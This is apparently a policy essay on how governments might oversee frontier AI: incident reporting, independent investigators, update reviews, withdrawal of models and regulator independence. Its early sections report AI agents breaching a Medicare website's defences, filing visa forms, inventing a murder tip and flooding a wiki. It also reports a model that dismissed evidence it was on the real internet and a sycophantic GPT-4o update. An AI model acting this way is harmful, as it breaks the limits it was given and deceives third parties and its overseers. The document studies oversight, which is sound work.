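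OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They took the website offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

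None of the three reporting regimes would clearly have made OpenAI act sooner.

| Rule | Deadline, counted from 12 August | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around the website's defences rather than OpenAI's monitoring |
| New York | 15 August | No. The law was not yet in force, and its definitions are the same as California's |
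| EU Code | 17 August, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful. The website was outside the EU and the model was for internal use |

OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report even if California had shortened its deadline to one day. Which events must be reported matters more than how quickly. A report under one of these rules would also normally have gone to officials in California, New York or Europe, while the flaw was on a server in Australia.

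OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agency a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A law can avoid this problem by providing for a short first notice and a full report later, as the EU Code does.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. It makes sense to delay publication until a website's owner has repaired it, since attackers could use the information, but this is no reason to delay a private warning to the owner.

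### Visa forms, a murder tip and the case for compulsory reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused several American government websites. One model had submitted the 20 incomplete visa applications that became the Super Intelligence Force's first case. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, but MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. If PJ Media's dates are right, the State Department did not learn of most of the applications' origin for more than a year.

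Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on random web pages when it found a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting and submitted it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The police website's filter treated the message as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October.

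In both the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything was wrong:

| | Incident to discovery | Discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare website | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can't shorten the time before an incident is discovered. It may even lengthen it, because a company that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report. The law should therefore also require developers to check the logs of any model that can reach outside systems, perhaps within a week of each run. OpenAI's review involved billions of runs, so much of that checking would have to be automatic.

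The Super Intelligence Force responded to the visa case by saying that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage were "not optional". PJ Media points out that the statement included no penalty. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, rejects the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk. He also argues that reports would let companies and agencies identify possible harms and coordinate their response. His argument for reports is strong in cases like these, since outsiders can rarely trace a strange request to a particular model.

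Some incidents reveal a problem without causing measurable harm. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that this doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU Code's categories. Yet agents that publish thousands of messages where nobody expects them could use such a site to coordinate an attack.

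A better trigger would be any action by a model on someone else's system that neither the developer nor the system's owner had authorised, whatever the damage. It would cover the Medicare website, the visa forms, the murder tip and the wiki. But it could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. If one run in a million qualified, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Developers could send an immediate notice when a model had got past a security measure or affected a public service, and list the rest in a monthly summary.

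Companies may also fear that reporting an incident will invite a lawsuit. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that, for high-risk systems, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm adds that nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice.

### Investigators who don't work for the regulator

Officials can learn from a company's report that an incident happened, but the company may not know why, or may prefer a flattering explanation. Anthropic brought in METR to investigate the cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, the first agreement ran for eight weeks and both sides had to agree to any extension, though the company said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. Anthropic's own investigation had found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence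 that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to do harm to complete a task. These findings are candid, but an investigator who needs the company's consent to continue is in a weak position if the company dislikes the results.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. The board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. It doesn't write rules, certify aircraft or fine anyone, so it has no earlier approval of its own to defend.

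Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and must preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board can demand documents and testimony. It usually invites the manufacturer, the airline, the FAA and the unions to contribute technical experts, but excludes lawyers and insurers. These participants help collect the facts, but the board alone decides the probable cause. It then makes recommendations, which the FAA may reject. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to speak openly.

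After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers. It also criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing. An FAA inquiry might have reached the same conclusion about Boeing, but would have found it harder to criticise the FAA itself. The NTSB could not establish who had removed the panel in the factory and failed to bolt it back, because Boeing had no record of the work.

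An AI investigation board would need similar powers over evidence. Developers would have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions, records of its tool use and the settings of its test environment. Under a rule that let them delete logs after 30 days, the evidence in the Medicare case would have been lost. With good records, the board would have an advantage over crash investigators, because it could put the same model in the same situation 1,000 times and count how often it misbehaved.

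Aviation also has an international agreement on which country investigates an accident. The country where it happens normally leads, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. A similar agreement for AI would have put Australian investigators in charge of the Medicare case, with American officials helping them get OpenAI's records.

The United States has already tried a board of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with discouraging results. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence. In 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American phone companies. A board for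 AI would be safer from such a dismissal if Congress created it by statute.

### How pilots can report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

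The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began to collect the reports. Its analysts read each report, sometimes phone the pilot for details, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA pays for the system but can't use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

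A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it another way. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The system has received more than two million reports. They can reveal a problem before anyone dies, though not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary.

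AI employees have much narrower protection. California forbids developers to punish employees for reporting violations of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but these rules cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report violations. An OpenAI engineer who noticed last May that agents were leaving one another notes might have had neither a job covered by these rules nor enough evidence of a catastrophic risk.

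An AI version of the pilots' system would accept reports of anything odd from any employee or contractor. It should be run by an office that can't fine the company and that sends anonymous summaries to every developer. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, since there are thousands of pilots but perhaps only five people who work on a particular training run. Analysts might have to wait until several companies had reported a similar problem before describing it. As with pilots, the protection should not cover deliberate violations, and reporting to this office should not replace the company's duty to notify the people its model had harmed.

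### Which updates need a new review

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A regulator would be tempted to ignore a small update like this to a familiar product.

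The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If retraining the software always required a new review, a company might leave an outdated version in hospitals. In 2022 Congress therefore wrote "predetermined change control plans" into law. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

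In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, the plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 90 per cent of strokes in a set of scans that weren't used to develop it. If the new version finds only 88 per cent, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to make the program look for tumours, because that would change the intended use.

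A frontier developer could write a plan for routine retraining similar to those used for medical devices. The plan would name the tests for cyber, biological and other dangerous abilities and set limits in advance, and the developer would send the results to the regulator. The comparison is imperfect because training that makes a general-purpose model better at repairing software may also make it better at attacking software. The plan would therefore have to include tests for abilities the developer had not tried to change.

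The regulator should also compare each update with the last version it reviewed, not just with the previous update. Suppose a rule requires a new review if a model's success rate on a hacking test rises by more than 10 per cent, and each update raises it by 5 per cent. No single update triggers a review, but after 20 updates the success rate is 1.05<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.7 times the original. If the regulator compared each update with the reviewed version, the second update would trigger a new review.

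The following division would let most updates through quickly:

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors or strengthening filters | The developer repeats the standard tests and keeps a record |
| Retraining under an accepted plan | The developer may release the model if it stays within the limits, and sends in the results |
| New tools, such as access to payments, or much longer unattended work | Officials review the model together with the new tools |
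| Weaker safeguards, or a test result above the agreed limit | Officials carry out a new review before the change |
| Publishing the parameters | Officials carry out a full review and must reach a decision first |

California's law requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. A state review body should make that decision itself, because a developer could otherwise avoid a review by calling a new model an update.

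### Taking a product off the market

A regulator that learns of a problem after approval needs a way to find out how serious it is. The FDA can require companies to run further studies of approved medicines and of some devices. In 2012 it ordered studies of the surgical mesh that it later removed from the market. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to run a particular test within, say, two weeks, and restrict the model if the developer refused.

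The FDA can also act before a study is complete. If a device would probably cause serious injury or death, the agency can order the maker to stop distributing it and, after offering a hearing, can order a recall. Withdrawing approval from a medicine often takes much longer. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company complete another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the company defended the drug. Makena kept its approval until April 2023, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models.

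EU law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product, from recall, which also covers products that customers already have. The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models include recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the two measures are almost the same, because the developer can cut off every customer at once.

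Withdrawing a model quickly is useful in an emergency, but customers may depend on it. When Anthropic disabled Fable in June, customers lost access for 19 days. A hospital that used a model to sort urgent messages could not wait that long. The law could require developers to keep an older, reviewed model available, so that customers would still have a model to use if officials took a dangerous one offline.

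### Why nobody can recall published weights

Withdrawal has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), because copies remain on private computers. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta requested their removal, but copies continued to circulate.

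Suppose criminals use a model to cause $10 million in damage a week, and officials discover this after eight weeks. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, officials can stop the misuse after $80 million in damage. If the weights are public and the misuse continues at the same rate for two years, the damage exceeds $1 billion. In practice, the weekly damage would probably fall as potential victims repaired their systems. Defenders could also use the open model to find flaws, and no government or company could suddenly cut off their access. Despite these advantages, officials could not withdraw the public weights if they had misjudged the danger.

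A review before publication should assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Testers should train the model further on dangerous tasks and connect it to the best tools available, since other people will do so later. They should also leave a safety margin for tools that don't exist yet.

A developer could first offer the model through its own servers or a commercial host for several months. The regulator would have incident reports from real use before it decided whether the developer could publish the weights. This would delay small developers and cost them money, so it makes sense only for models near a dangerous threshold. It also would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights elsewhere.

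Theft can have the same result for a closed model. Under California's definitions, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty under that law to report it until someone was hurt. The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. California should make the theft itself reportable, because officials who learn of it early can at least warn hospitals, banks and power companies before an attack.

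## Independence, expertise and money

A state review body can end up serving the industry it reviews or the politicians who appoint its leaders. Companies can influence officials by offering them well-paid jobs and by explaining a technology the officials barely understand. A president or minister can dismiss officials, cut the body's budget or stop its reports. One old safeguard is to separate the people who regulate an industry from the people who promote it, although American governments have tended to do this only after a scandal.

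### Agencies that promoted what they policed

The Atomic Energy Commission had to help companies build reactors and also decide whether those reactors were safe. By the early 1970s it was spending heavily on a new type of reactor, while its safety researchers complained that they had too little money. The conflict became public in 1972, during long hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's fuel if a pipe breaks. Engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling rules, and some described pressure to keep quiet.

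In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Its regulatory staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased areas of the sea to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their platforms. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that almost a third of the staff in one of the agency's royalty programmes had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico.

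On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. A national commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety work at the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling, and that its staff lacked the training to judge deepwater drilling. By October 2011 the government had split the agency into three bodies, for leasing, revenue and safety. Yet in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement procedures from before the disaster.

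A regulator with no duty to promote its industry may become too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to write into its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. That is a reasonable instruction for an agency weighing costs, and it does not set sales targets or make the agency responsible for the industry's success.

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has a mandate uncomfortably close to the second kind. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) told advisers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, that the administration had asked Congress to raise the centre's 2027 budget partly to speed up AI innovation and secure America's "marketplace dominance". The same request would have CAISI test commercial models for cyber and biological dangers. If its testers reported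 a serious fault in the best American model, they would damage a product the centre is meant to promote.

The EU's AI Office also does both jobs. According to the European Commission, it enforces the rules on general-purpose models and promotes an "innovative ecosystem" for AI. It has separate units for AI safety and for "Excellence in AI and Robotics", but both report to the same leadership.

### Where to put an AI reviewer

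The simplest choice is to leave the job in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already has experienced testers and agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, has argued for making CAISI permanent by statute because he considers it unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported a statute but wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards.

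CAISI has had little influence despite being in the right department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department took them offline in June, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, the treasury secretary and business leaders competed to influence it instead.

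The White House has also intervened directly in the centre. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally to one of its own offices. (The administration has renamed the centre CAISSI, adding "super intelligence" to its title.) Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

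Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department. The Department of Energy has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The Pentagon knows about military uses. A security agency such as the National Security Agency (NSA) can protect secret tests, but it has its own uses for the flaws a model finds and would tend to neglect harms unrelated to security. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review should also cover matters such as privacy and the reliability of information.

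| Possible home | Advantage | Main conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Has testers and agreements with developers | Promotes American business |
| NSA | Has classified knowledge and secure facilities | Could exploit the flaws it learns about |
| Department of Energy | Has scientists and very large computers | Works with the companies it would review |
| Independent commission | Several members can check one another | The president can probably dismiss them all |

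### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For 90 years, Congress could make a commission fairly independent by forbidding the president to dismiss its members without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming such a reason. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed this protection.

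The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the judges considered the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and take companies to court all executive. A commission that could block an AI model would almost certainly use executive power too. One that only tested models and published the results might have a better argument for protection against removal, since the court did not define the limits of executive power.

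The ruling formally concerned only the FTC, but a legal analysis in the National Law Review, *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), interprets it as extending to bodies such as the NRC. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics quickly raised the same possibility. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

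The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. Either way, a new AI commission could hardly claim a similar history. Congress can copy the Fed's methods of managing risk more easily than its governors' job security. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has pointed to those methods as an example for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

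Congress can still limit a president's control in some ways. It can require the Senate to confirm the members, set a minimum number who must be present, or require more than a simple majority for a decision. For example, if a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act, at least one member of the other party has to agree.

If the president dismissed the two opposition members and left their seats empty, the remaining three could not reach four votes. The effect would depend on whether the body votes to approve releases or to block them. If every model needed a license, all releases would stop, but if the body could only block releases, it could no longer stop any model and the president would have disabled the regulator. Something similar happened to the National Labor Relations Board in 2025, when Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox,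 and the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year. It is also unclear whether Congress may still reserve seats for the opposition.

Federal judges keep their jobs for life, which is an argument for the part of Anthropic's draft bill that would have a judge decide whether to halt a model. The ruling also doesn't apply to state officials, such as California's attorney general. Neither judges nor state officials can replace a technical agency, but both could hold a developer to the law when the White House would prefer not to.

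### Who pays the regulator

Industry fees pay for about two thirds of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) work on human medicines. In the 2026 financial year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. The NRC recovers more than 80 per cent of its budget from the companies it regulates. Both arrangements spare taxpayers, but the NRC passes its fees to the Treasury and Congress sets its budget. The FDA keeps its fees, and every five years it negotiates with the drug industry over their size and the performance goals the agency will meet in return.

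Nobody has shown that the fees themselves make the FDA lenient. Congress introduced fees and deadlines together in 1992, so researchers struggle to separate their effects. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that reviews became faster when the FDA had more money for staff, whether the money came from companies or from taxpayers. This suggests that Congress could have sped up reviews just as much with public money.

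Standards of evidence changed as the fees grew. Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim reported in 2020 that 81 per cent of new drugs approved in 1995–97 had at least two main trials supporting them, compared with 53 per cent in 2015–17. But Congress had also created faster routes to approval, and companies were developing more drugs for rare diseases, which have fewer patients to enrol in trials. Critics worry more about the five-yearly negotiations than about the payments, because the negotiations give companies a regular chance to bargain over how their regulator works.

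An AI review body could avoid that problem by using the NRC's funding model. Congress would set the budget and divide the cost among developers, who would pay the same whether a model passed or failed. If the body cost $100 million a year and six developers split that equally, each would pay about $17 million. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would be fairer to smaller ones.

### Testers, salaries and computers

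Current budgets are much smaller than that. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in the 2026 financial year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from House members for full funding of this work. Transformer puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan. CAISI's $10 million appropriation would cover model access for 25 investigations like METR's into the attack on Hugging Face, with nothing left for salaries.

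The administration requested $28 million for CAISI in 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's figures. The same request would cut NIST's budget by 28 per cent, excluding projects added by individual members of Congress. A bill to make CAISI permanent would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios also told Congress that more money would help.

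| | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
| UK AISI | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure | More than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, which also has priority access to computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. The extra money seems to help. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documents on their summer models, credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. But the British institute has no more legal independence than CAISI. It is part of the government department for science and technology, which also promotes Britain's AI industry.

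The EU has the strongest legal powers but has had trouble finding people to use them. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and it hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. When a member of the European Parliament asked in 2026 whether the office had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, the Commission replied that most of its AI safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Members of the Parliament have proposed guaranteeing the office enough staff with a deep understanding of AI (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

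Salaries are a harder problem than the total budget. Employees on the US government's general pay scale cannot earn much more than $197,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. At that rate, CAISI's appropriation would cover stock awards for fewer than seven employees. Hatheway adds that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners control nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

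A government doesn't have to match these salaries. Some specialists will accept less for a few years because the work matters or they will see models from every developer. Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more than the normal federal scale, and it could do the same for AI reviewers. It could also require developers to supply the computing power for a test, as long as officials decide how much they need and what to run.

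### Outside experts and their votes

A regulator that can't employ enough specialists can ask outside specialists for advice. The FDA selects the members of its advisory committees, mostly doctors and statisticians from universities. A committee for medicines usually also has a consumer representative, and an industry representative who can't vote. Before each meeting, members disclose any shares, grants or consulting fees connected with the product or its competitors. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict of interest, or publish a waiver if it needs that person's expertise.

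Some conflicts of interest matter more than others. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied FDA advisory committee votes on medicines from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company under review voted in its favour 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. An adviser who consults for OpenAI alone may therefore be a greater risk than one who also consults for Google and Anthropic, although the second may favour the industry as a whole.

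Disclosure before a meeting can't reveal rewards that come later. In 2018 the journal Science examined 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had backed, or from those makers' competitors. This doesn't prove that anyone sold a vote, since companies like to work with leading specialists anyway. But an adviser may expect such rewards when voting, so a state review body could bar advisers from accepting money from a developer for a year after they vote on its model.

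The FDA does not have to follow its committees. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found in 2019 that it had departed from 22 per cent of their recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases. A later study by Joseph Daval and colleagues, covering 2010 to 2021, found a different pattern for new drugs. The FDA approved 97 per cent of those that a committee had supported, but also a third of those that a committee had opposed. The two studies counted different kinds of decision, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA was consulting its committees less often, which gives them fewer chances to object.

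The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company concluded that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

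The FDA approved the drug the following June because it removed deposits of a protein from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members, including Kesselheim, resigned. FDA staff and Biogen had prepared a joint briefing document for the committee, and a congressional investigation later criticised their unusually close cooperation. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

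The committee did not prevent the approval, but its public vote showed doctors and insurers how weak the experts thought the evidence was. Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials. An AI committee's vote could similarly influence a hospital or bank deciding whether to buy a model. A regulator that changes its argument after a negative vote should have to take the new argument back to the committee.

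A committee gives little protection from the government of the day if a minister can replace all its members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and appointed replacements.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. FDA advisers normally wait for the agency to ask a question, but the European panel can start an inquiry itself by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". It may do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

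After an alert, the Commission may investigate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't have to do either. An official who wants to avoid a dispute with an American company could leave the alert unanswered. The panel would have more influence if the Commission had to publish a reply within, say, 30 days, with any trade secrets removed.

### Moving between regulator and industry

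People who understand frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also worked there. Some officials later join the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Similarly, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in 2016 that of 26 cancer and blood specialists who had left the FDA, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies.

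The prospect of a job can make an official lenient. One inspector at the Minerals Management Service examined four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But an official may also want to impress future employers by being tough. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively. An AI tester may have both incentives, since a developer might hire someone who finds difficult flaws but avoid someone who publicises them.

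A ban on hiring from industry would leave a review body without people who know how developers train their models. Officials can instead give up their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer. This works for an engineer, because a colleague can take over the case. It's harder for a director, who would have to stay out of decisions about one of only half a dozen companies and might still favour it by being strict with its rivals. Choosing a director from outside the industry, with deputies from inside it, would avoid much of this problem.

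The rules on where reviewers may work after they leave also need care. American law permanently bars former federal officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, but most may take a job at that company and advise colleagues behind the scenes. The law is stricter for senior bank examiners, who may not work for a bank for a year after leaving if they had continuing responsibility for it during at least two months of their last year.

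The same rule would suit embedded evaluators and the people who lead a model's review. A one-year ban on working for any AI company would be safer, but it would deter the specialists Kratsios hopes to recruit for short "tours of duty", unless the government paid them during that year.

Published dissents can protect an honest reviewer whose superiors are under pressure. Before the advisory committee voted on aducanumab, the FDA released its own statistician's objections to the drug alongside the joint document, which showed outsiders that the agency's experts disagreed. CAISI's staff have no such outlet while the administration keeps their reports private. Congress could require the review body to publish its test findings, each member's vote and any dissent with every decision, except for details that would help an attacker. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court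 has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies, so a duty to publish could probably survive a court challenge even though protection from dismissal has not. A president could still dismiss a commissioner for dissenting, but the dissent would already be public.
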